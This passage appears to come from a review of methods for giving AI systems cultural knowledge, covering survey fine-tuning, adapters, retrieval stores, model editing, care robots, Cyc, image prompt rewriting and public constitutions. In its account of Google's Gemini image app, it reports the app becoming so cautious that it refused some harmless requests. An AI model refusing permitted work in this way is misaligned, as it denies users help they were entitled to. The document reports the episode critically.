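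| Model | Diversity before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning without US and Australian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| People | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the models used an average of between 2.1 and 2.7 different answers per question, compared with 3.6 for people. After fine-tuning, they used between 1.1 and 1.7. Gemma 2 then gave practically the same answer to a question whether the prompt described a Nigerian, a Russian or a New Zealander.

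The surviving answer was usually the most common one, but not always. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to a middle option because it is close to most people's answers.

The arithmetic does not support that explanation. When more than half of people choose one option, that option is the median, and always giving it minimises the average distance to everyone's answers. If the remaining answers are spread in the order the paper implies, "trust somewhat" would score about 79 for alignment and "do not trust very much" about 74. The models therefore converged on an answer that was worse even by the alignment measure. One possible reason is that a different option was the most common in the small training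 sample, which Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen to contain varied answers.

Part of the flattening may come from how the models produced their answers. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero both before and after fine-tuning, so the models always gave their most likely answer. At that setting, a small change in probability can change the answer completely. Sampling would probably have recovered some of the lost variety. But the temperature setting is unlikely to explain all of the loss, because a model that had learned each country's most common answer would still give different answers for different countries at temperature zero.

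Larger models may well keep more of the differences between countries, since they make better use of a country named in the prompt. Differences within a country are harder to preserve, whatever the model's size. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. If such traits predict so little, the best single guess at two Mexicans' answers will usually be the same, and a better model will make that guess with more confidence.

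The training objective matters too. When the examples are individual people's answers, as they were here, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match the shares in the population. Flattening is then a failure to reach the optimum, and better training or sampled answers might reduce it. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on each group's most common answer, for which the optimum is to give that answer every time. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. If answer *k* earns a reward *rₖ* and the model gives it with probability *pₖ*, the expected reward is

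$$\sum_k p_k r_k$$

This sum is largest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which reduces this concentration. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but this calculation gives no reason to expect reward-based training to do better unless the reward depends on the spread of answers.

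Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by recording the 100 most active units in every layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the units in the top 100 before fine-tuning were still there afterwards. They suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network that lacks the capacity to represent minority views. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they do not present them as proof of cause and effect.

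For some people, fine-tuning reduced alignment as well as variety. In Qwen2.5, alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for the Nigerian group that the models represented worst. Zhang and colleagues write that fine-tuning harmed this group in every model family. Their own figures contradict this, because alignment rose in three of the six models trained on the full data. Leaving out the American and Australian data did not help the group, as alignment then fell in all six.

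### What people can see and undo

The effect sizes are not directly comparable because each study used its own measure. The methods differ more clearly in what people can inspect.

| Method | Effect in its own test | Main side effect or gap | What people can read | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Link to the chosen gender words removed | Neighbouring words still reveal it | The word lists | Restore the old vectors |
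| Balanced examples | Smaller bias in a pronoun test | Other skews in the text remain | The examples | Train again |
| Optimised prompt | Distance 59% lower to 39% higher than with a plain prompt | Gains vary by country | The whole instruction | Delete it |
| Adapter for five American groups | Distance 17% lower | 50% higher for Chinese people | The training answers | Remove the adapter |
| Adapter for each culture | 3 to 26 points better at moderation | Wrong adapter if the culture is unclear | The examples and the adapter chosen | Remove one culture's adapter |
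| CoCoA | Western preference down from 43% to 24% | Untested on several cultures at once | The paired sentences | Remove the adapter |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Alignment up by 1.7 to 11.9 points | Diversity below 11, against 37.9 for people | The survey answers | Return to the original model |

A plain prompt is the sensible place to start for a company that knows which country its users are in. It costs almost nothing, anyone can read it, and in these tests it sometimes worked better than an optimised one. But a model may not follow the prompt, or may lack the knowledge it calls for. Separate adapters look like the better choice when a prompt fails on a specific task, as long as the developer measures the results for each group and checks how varied the answers remain.

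Being able to remove an adapter gives developers much less control than being able to correct it. If an adapter for Japan has wrongly learned that a potted plant is a suitable gift for a hospital patient, a developer can switch off everything the adapter contains about Japan, or retrain it with new examples and risk changing other answers, as happened with Bielik. A Japanese reader can't find and delete the rule about plants because no line in the adapter states it.

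## Can cultural knowledge be written down so that people can inspect and correct it?

People can write down many customs and keep them in a knowledge base outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up the entries relevant to a question, adds them to the prompt and shows the user which ones it added. Anyone can read an entry, and an editor can change it without retraining the model. It is harder to make sure that the program finds the right entry and that the model follows it, and experiments have had mixed results. The knowledge base also leaves out tacit knowledge, which people use but can't easily put into words.

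### From an entry to an answer

GPT-4 Turbo wrongly classed a potted plant as an acceptable gift for a hospital patient in Japan. The Japanese for "take root" sounds like a word for being confined to bed, so a plant with roots suggests a long illness. Suppose a knowledge base contains the same mistake. The sources, figures and dates in this example are invented.

| Field | Wrong entry | Corrected entry |
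|---|---|---|
| Claim | A potted plant is a good gift | A potted plant is a bad gift, because its roots suggest a long stay |
| Community | Japan | Adults in Japan |
| Situation | Any illness | Visiting a patient in hospital |
| Source | Travel website | Survey of 200 adults in Japan |
| Agreement | Not recorded | 88% |
| Exceptions | None | The patient has asked for a plant |
| Date | 2019 | 2026 |

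A user asks whether to take a potted orchid to a colleague in hospital in Osaka. The program converts the question into a vector, compares it with the vectors of all the entries, and adds the three most similar entries to the prompt. One of these entries is wrong, and the model recommends the orchid. The program prints that entry and its source below the answer, so a Japanese reader sees that the advice comes from a travel website and objects. After an editor replaces the entry, the same question retrieves the new one, and the model should advise against the orchid.

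The correction changes the advice and the source that users see. It leaves answers about Japanese weddings alone, because the model's parameters are the same as before. For that reason, the model may also go on making the old mistake:

- If the user doesn't mention Japan or Osaka, the program may not find the entry.
- The model may follow what it learned in training even with the entry in the prompt.
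- In a story set in Tokyo, a visitor may still arrive with an orchid, since nobody asked about gifts.
- The model may apply the rule too widely and warn against all flowers.

Let *r* be the probability that the program finds the entry, *u* the probability that the model follows it, and *b* the probability that the model would otherwise have answered correctly anyway. Then

$$P(\text{correct})=ru+(1-ru)\,b$$

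If *r* and *u* are both 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the model gives the right advice 85% of the time. An editor should therefore test a correction by asking the question in several wordings, trying a case that falls under the exception, and checking that unrelated answers haven't changed.

A knowledge-base entry shown under an answer was in the prompt, but the model may not have used it. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) asked models for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. The right answer was "coffee", for the Ethiopian Coffee club. Some versions with a knowledge base got it right although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. One had retrieved only a general text about sport in Ethiopia, which may have steered the model away from foreign teams such as Real Madrid. A better test is to remove the entry and ask again.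 If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the entry.

### Editing the model instead

Developers can also try to correct the fact inside the model. In a simple version of model editing, a matrix *W* in one layer turns a vector *k*, which represents a subject, into a vector that carries what the model associates with it. To make the matrix return a new vector *v*\* for that subject, the developer changes it to

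$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The output for any other subject *k*₂ also moves, by the same correction multiplied by (*k* · *k*₂)/(*k* · *k*). If the vectors for potted plants and cut flowers have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, cut flowers receive 60% of the correction meant for potted plants. More careful methods choose the change to limit this spillover.

An edit of this kind needs no search, so it could also affect the story set in Tokyo. But anyone checking the rule later would find only a changed matrix, with no source, exceptions or date. Such edits are also more awkward for customs than for facts like "The capital of France is Paris", which has one subject and one answer. The rule about plants depends on the country, the place and the patient's wishes.

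*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) cites earlier work in which further pretraining made models forget other things and retrieval did better than fine-tuning. A store that the model retrieves from is therefore more practical than retraining for knowledge that people expect to dispute and revise.

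### Care robots that start with a guess

Even a correct entry about a group may be wrong about one of its members. CARESSES, a joint EU–Japanese project that began in 2017, designed robots to care for older people with this problem in mind. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) defines a culturally competent robot as one that knows the general characteristics of a culture, takes into account that individuals differ, and adapts its perception and actions to cultural differences. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) treats a person's nationality as a hint about their cultural identity. Caregivers and experts in transcultural nursing supply the initial knowledge, and the robot adds to it in conversation.

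Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021) describe the store's three layers in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents*, using a fictional English resident, Dorothy Smith, as their example.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Topics from all the cultures covered, and links between them | Green tea is a kind of tea |
| Cultural | Likelihood that a member of the culture likes a topic, and sentences about it | English people probably like tea |
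| Personal | What the robot has learned about this resident | Mrs Smith likes tea very much |

The general layer is the same for everyone, so an English resident can also talk about coffee or Bollywood films. The cultural layer only affects which topics the robot tries first. The robot might mention that many English people love tea and ask Mrs Smith whether she does. Her answer is stored in the personal layer and replaces the guess.

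Bayes' rule shows how such a guess can change with evidence. Suppose that 80% of English residents like tea. When the robot suggests tea as a topic, those who like it agree 90% of the time and the others 20%. After one refusal, the probability that a resident likes tea is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.8}=\frac13$$

After a second refusal, the probability is 6%. A robot that knew nothing about the resident's culture and started at 50% would drop to 11% after one refusal. The cultural guess saves time with typical residents, but others have to refuse tea once more before the robot abandons the guess. These numbers are invented, but CARESSES combined its knowledge store with a Bayesian network, a model that updates linked probabilities in this way.

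The robot builds its sentences from pieces that people wrote. When people attach a pattern such as "Do you like …?" to coffee, the robot can also use it for espresso, because the store lists espresso as a kind of coffee. The version that Grassi and colleagues tested had 2,470 topics and 24,033 sentences built this way. Correcting a pattern corrects every sentence built from it, but an error in a pattern also appears in all of those sentences.

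No language model writes the replies, so an old belief from training can't reappear in them. Grassi and colleagues consider this safer for frail older people and children than a system trained on internet conversations, because such a system may produce offensive language. However, the robot can say only what people have prepared for it. The personal layer also holds sensitive information, including relatives' names and where they live, so it needs more protection than a list of customs.

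### The care-home trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents, of whom 45 agreed to take part and 33 completed the trial. Fifteen of these described their culture as English, fifteen as Indian and three as Japanese.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of three groups. Twelve had a Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with the knowledge base for their own culture. Eleven had a Pepper with a smaller, general knowledge base and no information about their culture. The other ten had their usual care and no robot. Residents with a robot did not know which version they had, and could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

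With an English resident, the first version might wave and suggest football or Hollywood films, while the second might bow and ask about sumo wrestling. Both learned individual preferences in the second week, but only the first generalized from them. For example, if a resident liked sumo, it inferred that they might like other things from Japan.

| Measure | Own-culture robot (12) | General robot (11) | No robot (10) |
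|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing, 0–100, before and after | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness, 8–32, before and after | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's perceived cultural competence, 0–28, after one and two weeks | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

The change in emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the own-culture robot than with no robot (*p* = 0.019), mostly because scores fell by 15 points in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents in that group may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. The researchers compared these two groups on twelve measures. If the robot had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. Loneliness and physical health did not change significantly.

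To find out whether the cultural knowledge helped, one has to compare the two robots. After two weeks, residents rated the own-culture robot 1.15 points higher for cultural competence. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.91^2}{12}+\frac{4.00^2}{11}}\approx1.47$$

The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the rating of the own-culture robot improved more between the first and second week, but by their figures it rose by 1.6 points and the other robot's rating rose by 1.8. The rise in both groups could come from personalisation, which both robots had, or from residents getting used to the robot.

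The trial cautiously supports putting a talking robot in a care home, but it provides hardly any evidence about the cultural layer. If the true difference in ratings is 1.15 points, a trial would need about 143 residents per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Papadopoulos and colleagues had two robots and needed ten months to test 33 residents, so they could not have run a trial of that size.

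### Knowledge from communities and from the web

According to *Native Processing*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the consultancy Intelligent Voices of Wisdom (IVOW) held a workshop in September 2021 at which Native Americans used their cultural knowledge to relabel pictures. Image software had labelled a bundle of ceremonial sage "ice cream", and participants used words such as "sacred". The software had labelled a picture of Navajo children separated from their parents "crowd" and "audience", and participants added "genocide" and "tragedy". The software's labels for the second picture were accurate but incomplete, and only people who knew the history could supply what was missing.

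IVOW's Indigenous Knowledge Graph holds recipes and stories about their origins from Iran, East Timor, Samoa and several North American peoples. Users query it through a chatbot, Sina Storyteller, which responds to a request for a Cherokee recipe with a recipe and a scripted story. A correction to the recipe would therefore reach every user who asks for it, whereas a correction to a language model might not. But the chatbot can't return a recipe for a dish that nobody has entered.

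Larger collections of cultural knowledge come from text that people wrote for other purposes. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022) introduced CANDLE, which collects statements about cultures from the web. Its developers filtered out many offensive statements but warn against using the rest in applications without a thorough review. CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia, and CultureBank draws on social media. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that about 19% of the entries in CultureAtlas and 25% of those in CultureBank concern the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

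*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) prompts GPT-4o for if–then statements about topics such as breakfast in Indonesia, and links them into chains. The statements may repeat the model's mistakes and reflect an outsider's view of Indonesia. But an Indonesian can read and correct a written statement, which is impossible while the knowledge exists only in the model's parameters.

A cultural knowledge store also has to separate what people believe from what a system should assume. Marinucci, Mazzuca and Gangemi (2022), in *Exposing implicit biases and stereotypes in human and artificial intelligence*, propose a public knowledge base of gender associations, taken from word vectors and psychological experiments, so that people can examine stereotypes as well as correct the algorithms. An entry could record that many people associate nursing with women. If the program added that entry to a prompt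 without labelling it as a common belief, the model might treat it as advice to call the nurse "she". This is a practical risk because SeeGULL, one of the four sources in Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' knowledge base, is a collection of stereotypes.

### Does looking things up help?

The results range from a large gain to a large loss. Poulenard and colleagues used questions about Latin American culture, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked about everyday life in ten countries, including Ethiopia. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's advice included a relevant norm. *MSQA* (2026) tested web search on short factual questions from many cultures.

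| Study and test | Model alone | With retrieved material |
|---|---|---|
| Poulenard and colleagues, Latin America | 60% | 93% with text, 90% with a knowledge graph |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, Ethiopia | 60% | 63% with a knowledge base, 74% with web search |
| *MSQA*, questions in the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 with web search |
| Zhang and colleagues, SafeWorld questions | 52% | 49–51% with stored norms |
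| Zhang and colleagues, CultureBank questions | 81% | 45–50% with stored norms |

Much of the difference depends on whether the store contains the answer. Poulenard and colleagues built their store from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles, and each question came from one of those articles. Their result shows what a small model can do when the answer is almost certainly in the store, which may not be the case for a real user's question.

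Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, built their store from only 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, or about five for each. It probably held nothing relevant to most questions, but the program gave the model the three closest entries anyway. A model that receives three irrelevant norms may write about those and leave out the right one. The experiment is therefore evidence against using so few norms more than against retrieval itself. It would be safer to let the program return nothing when no norm is relevant.

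Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had the model discard irrelevant entries from the knowledge base before it answered. This helped somewhat on questions about social norms, where an entry often matched only the country or only the situation. The best method varied between their three models, all small and now old. The knowledge base did not improve one model's answers to everyday questions.

Web search covers more but has other drawbacks. On a test that invites the model to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, Gemini gave the stereotyped answer considerably more often with search than without. Search also improves results unevenly, which *MSQA* attributes to search engines indexing local sources poorly and to models failing to connect what they find with the culture in question. *CultureForest* also found that the benefit of supplying norms grows with model size at first and then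 levels off, so a better store of knowledge will not be enough on its own.

Neither the knowledge base nor web search significantly changed how culturally informed people found Gemini's stories (*p* = 0.83). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked Gemini for stories set in ten countries and had nine people from each country rate them. With retrieved material, a story about a meal in Mexico named many more dishes and games. But Gemini sometimes summarised the search results instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

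### When people can read the knowledge but not change it

Even when people can read a store of cultural knowledge, the model may receive some of it in a form they cannot read. The knowledge graph of Poulenard and colleagues holds short triples, such as a dish, the relation "typical of" and a country, and people can trace each one to its article. When the model received only the triples as text, it answered 73–76% of the questions correctly. The researchers raised this to 90% by training a component that compresses the selected triples into a vector and puts it in front of the prompt. With the vector and no text, the model still reached 86%, so most of the graph's benefit came through numbers that people cannot read. Plain passages reached 93% but took up about three times as much of the prompt.

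Zhang and colleagues replaced the store with a model trained to write the norms that apply to a situation. A second model received these norms and wrote the reply. On the SafeWorld questions, the share of replies with a relevant norm rose from 52% to 77%. An untrained version of the first model already raised the share to 73%, so most of the gain did not come from the training. In a smaller check by human readers, an untrained version given three examples did slightly better than the trained one.

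Users can read these norms before the reply, but correcting them is harder. If the first model wrongly writes that potted plants are welcome in Japanese hospitals, deleting the sentence fixes only that reply, and the model may repeat the mistake for the next user. The norms also have no source or date. A sensible compromise would be to let such a model propose entries for a permanent store and have people check them before they are added.

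### Lenat and Marcus's case for hand-written knowledge

Doug Lenat spent four decades building Cyc, the most ambitious attempt to write down what people take for granted. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce plausible text without reliable knowledge or reasoning, and should work with systems like Cyc.

Cyc holds tens of millions of statements written in a formal logic. Nearly all are true only by default, and people can add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. Each statement belongs to one or more of about 10,000 named contexts, such as a period, a place or a culture, so two statements can conflict without either being wrong. When arguments about an answer conflict, Cyc usually prefers the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak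 Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria, probably speaks Basque. It can list every step of its reasoning and the origin of every statement it used.

Editing Cyc's statements goes further than adding an entry to a prompt, because Cyc's logic determines its conclusions. If an editor deleted the statement about Vitoria, Cyc would use the one about Spain instead. Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc could check a language model's claims and supply true statements for its training, while the model could translate ordinary sentences into Cyc's logic. GPT-3's first attempt at this translation looked convincing but was badly garbled, and included a date touching a blue object. Newer models would probably do much better.

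The most obvious objection is cost. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years, and larger teams mostly got less done. But if it holds 20 million statements, each took about 12 minutes on average. At that rate, writing down 1,000 customs for each of 200 countries would take 20 person-years. Asking 30 local people about each custom, at a minute per answer, would add another 50. A large company could afford to write the entries, and most of the expense would go on checking whether people agree with them.

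Coverage is a harder problem. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc can't converse as well as a chatbot. A combined system could use written knowledge where it has an entry and the language model elsewhere, as long as it shows users which one each answer came from. This follows Kambhampati's advice, in Communications of the ACM, to give systems the explicit knowledge people already have and let them learn the rest.

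Entries also become outdated. If 3% of customs change each year and nobody updates the store, about a quarter of it will be out of date after ten years. Language models become outdated too, but editors can use the dates on entries to decide what to review first. Cyc's editors have a tool that flags new statements that contradict old ones, and they can often keep both by assigning them to different years.

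The last objection is brittleness, the tendency of rule-based systems to fail when a case does not quite fit the rules. A language model can help by matching unusual wording to the right entry. Defaults and exceptions also help, but they slow down reasoning. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs for speed. Its developers switched off the general-purpose program about ten years before the paper, after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

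Few researchers outside Lenat's company adopted Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which calls the system proprietary and complex, suggests that this may be because it is closed. Closed access is a serious drawback for cultural knowledge because a community can't correct an entry it can't access, even if the logic carefully records where the entry came from.

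### Corrections that users cannot see

Many image generators already add cultural knowledge to prompts without telling the user. A language model rewrites a short request into a detailed description, and a second model generates an image from it. Website users usually can't see this step or switch it off, though developers can read the rewritten prompts through the programming interface.

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) used that access to audit OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room, then made 31 versions of each prompt, one for each pair of language and place. One version, for example, asked in Italian for a living room in Italy. With the original 280, this made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

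Their first measure compares the rewritten prompt for a place, *c*, with the rewritten prompt that names no place. If *e* is the vector for a rewritten text, the difference is

$$\text{markedness}=1-\cos\big(e(\text{no place}),\,e(c)\big)$$

The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, which means its prompts stayed closest to the default. Finland reached 0.47. Language may explain some of that gap, because the default prompts were in English, like the American ones. A request for a Finnish living room should also produce a different description from a request for any living room.

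The second measure is better evidence of stereotyping. It averages the share of added words that are distinctive of a place with the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. For Swiss and Nordic settings, words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in 77–96% of prompts, whatever the subject. Prompts about advertising and politics in Finland included snow, and prompts set in Egypt included pyramids and sphinxes. Finland does have snow, but it doesn't belong in most of these pictures. An entry in a store of cultural knowledge could limit it to outdoor winter scenes.

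To check whether the rewriting affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. The prompts were in English and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, with kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom. Because the image model was the same each time, the rewriting must have caused the difference. The image models also introduced stereotypes themselves, adding bindis and dhotis to Indian scenes even with the original prompts. Another model described the pictures for the analysis, so its biases may have affected the size of the measured difference.

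In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, called the app's results "embarrassing and wrong" and explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a specific type of person or a historical setting. The app also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

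As the potted-plant example would put it, Google had a reasonable claim but lacked its exceptions. If the rule had been written down, a reviewer who read "show people of various ethnicities" next to an empty field for exceptions could have thought of historical pictures without generating any images. Reviewers might still have missed the problem. Users could also have seen why they got the picture they did.

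*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) demonstrates a more open way to steer an image model, using knowledge-graph entries that name a subject, its stereotyped depiction and an alternative. In its examples, image models given neutral prompts draw a politician as a man and set a pub in a Western scene. With the matching entry, Qwen-Image keeps the scene but moves away from the stereotype. These entries need exceptions too, or a request for a particular male politician could go wrong in the way Gemini's pictures did. Commercial systems could offer simpler control by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them delete details such as the snow before the model draws.

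## Who should decide what a system is taught about a culture?

People who live in a culture usually know its customs best, and each user knows best which ones apply to them. Experts and surveys can check and supplement what they say. But when a custom puts women at a disadvantage, understanding it doesn't settle what a system should do with it. A system can describe such a custom and discuss it politely without applying it to a decision about somebody's job.

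### The charge of culturalism

Any description of a culture risks stereotyping its members. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2023), in *Avoiding Culturalism in Technological Development*, call this mistake culturalism. They argue that people create culture in everyday dealings and keep reinterpreting it. Developers who convert it into traits, rules or scripts assign people characteristics that may have little to do with how those people see themselves. A rule in software also stays the same while the people it describes change, which Murphy and Largacha-Martínez call cultural drift.

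Murphy and Largacha-Martínez want designers to stop treating culture as a ready-made fix for a faulty product. They want users and other affected people to take part in design, implementation and evaluation through dialogue, not just occasional consultation. They say this dialogue requires designers to understand people's accounts as those people intend them. Designers should then make these local accounts the algorithm's main logic. They give no example of such a system, and it is unclear how a programmer would turn conflicting accounts into software.

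A knowledge-base entry can answer much of the objection if it gives the share of people who agree, the exceptions and the date. A system can also put a person's own preference ahead of the entry, as the care robots did when a resident turned down a conversation about tea. Writing nothing down would not get rid of generalisations, because a language model has already learned its own from text.

The objection is harder to answer about the choice of questions. If researchers ask people whether a potted plant is a good gift for a hospital patient, the resulting entry can show how many disagree, but not that most of them care more about who visits than about what the visitor brings, because nobody asked about that. People from the culture therefore need a say in choosing the questions.

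### Experts, majorities, communities and users

| Source of authority | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Comparisons between cultures, and customs that insiders take for granted | May impose categories that matter little to insiders |
| Survey majorities | How many people hold a view | Cover only the questions asked, and can hide minorities |
| Community members | Meanings, exceptions and what should stay private | The people who speak may be the most powerful |
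| The user | Their own situation and wishes | Cannot speak for anyone else |

An outside framework can determine much of what a cultural test covers. Kashyap and colleagues took the categories for their test of cultural answers from UNESCO's framework for cultural statistics. One language model sorted the questions into these categories, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers, and another model approved them. The 30 categories that received questions include opera, zoos and video games, but none is specifically for marriage, inheritance or housework.

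The majority view in a survey has a reasonable claim to represent a population, but training a model on survey answers can crowd out minority views. Community members can add what a questionnaire leaves out, as Native Americans did when they relabelled pictures at the workshop described in *Native Processing*. However, a developer who consults a community may hear mainly from its leaders.

Users should be able to overrule an entry about their own lives, but not one about someone else's. An employer who runs hiring software, for example, is a user but has no right to decide which customs apply to the applicants.

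### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting members of the public write a model's principles. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses written principles, called a constitution, to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgements guide further training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than training on the choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate the principles.

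In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race with the recruiting company's tools. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

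To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. The score of a statement *s* is then the product of the probabilities that a member of each group *g* agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The participants fell into two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to reach the cut-off.

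*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly solves this problem. It protects groups that vote differently on many statements, and a cultural minority may not form such a group. If 5% of participants belong to a religious minority, and Polis places them all in the larger group, they make up about 7.5% of it. A statement that they all reject and everyone else accepts would score 0.925 and pass easily. The formula also gets stricter as the number of groups grows. With 90% support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so a more divided country would need a different cut-off.

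Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model fills gaps in a story with stereotypes. Its scores for language and mathematics were within half a point of the other model's.

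This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it follows its principles. They also warn that people elsewhere might choose other principles. When principles conflict, they left it to the model to weigh them, and a principle such as being as unbiased as possible gives little guidance when respecting a custom conflicts with treating women equally.

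### Judgements from five countries

A person can choose an answer only if it is among the options. Suppose somebody tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If developers ask people to choose among four secular replies, they cannot learn from the choices that some people wanted a religious reply.

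Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. One was a model's standard reply, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Twenty-one language models answered the same requests.

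The main analysis used the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but the models' English answers were nearly all secular and in favour of self-expression. The researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

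Asking a model for more answers does not help much if each one is an independent draw. If a model gives a traditional reply with probability *p*, the chance of at least one among four replies is

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

On average, 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one, so people who wanted a traditional reply had none to choose in the other 85%. If all requests were alike, the chance *p* that any single reply was traditional would be about 4%. When the researchers asked a model to write all four replies together and to represent diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%.

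They then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on a prompt, not just which reply one person preferred.

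More varied replies also made preferences easier to learn. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards one value at a time, with another model choosing the preferred replies. The tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time when trained on varied replies, but barely more often than chance when trained on ordinary ones.

The dataset shows where people disagree, but a language model wrote the options. The traditional replies are a model's prediction of what traditional people want to hear, and the annotators' explanations are the best chance of finding out where that prediction is wrong. The survey of 15,000 people covered four topics, including gender roles, but the main analysis leaves gender roles out.

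### Consent and control

Asking people for their judgement does not give them control over what happens to it. The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them with the involvement of the Māori data network Te Mana Raraunga, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them, and that others must respect their authority to control it. People who work with the data must show how they use it to support Indigenous self-determination, and Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing must come first from collection onwards.

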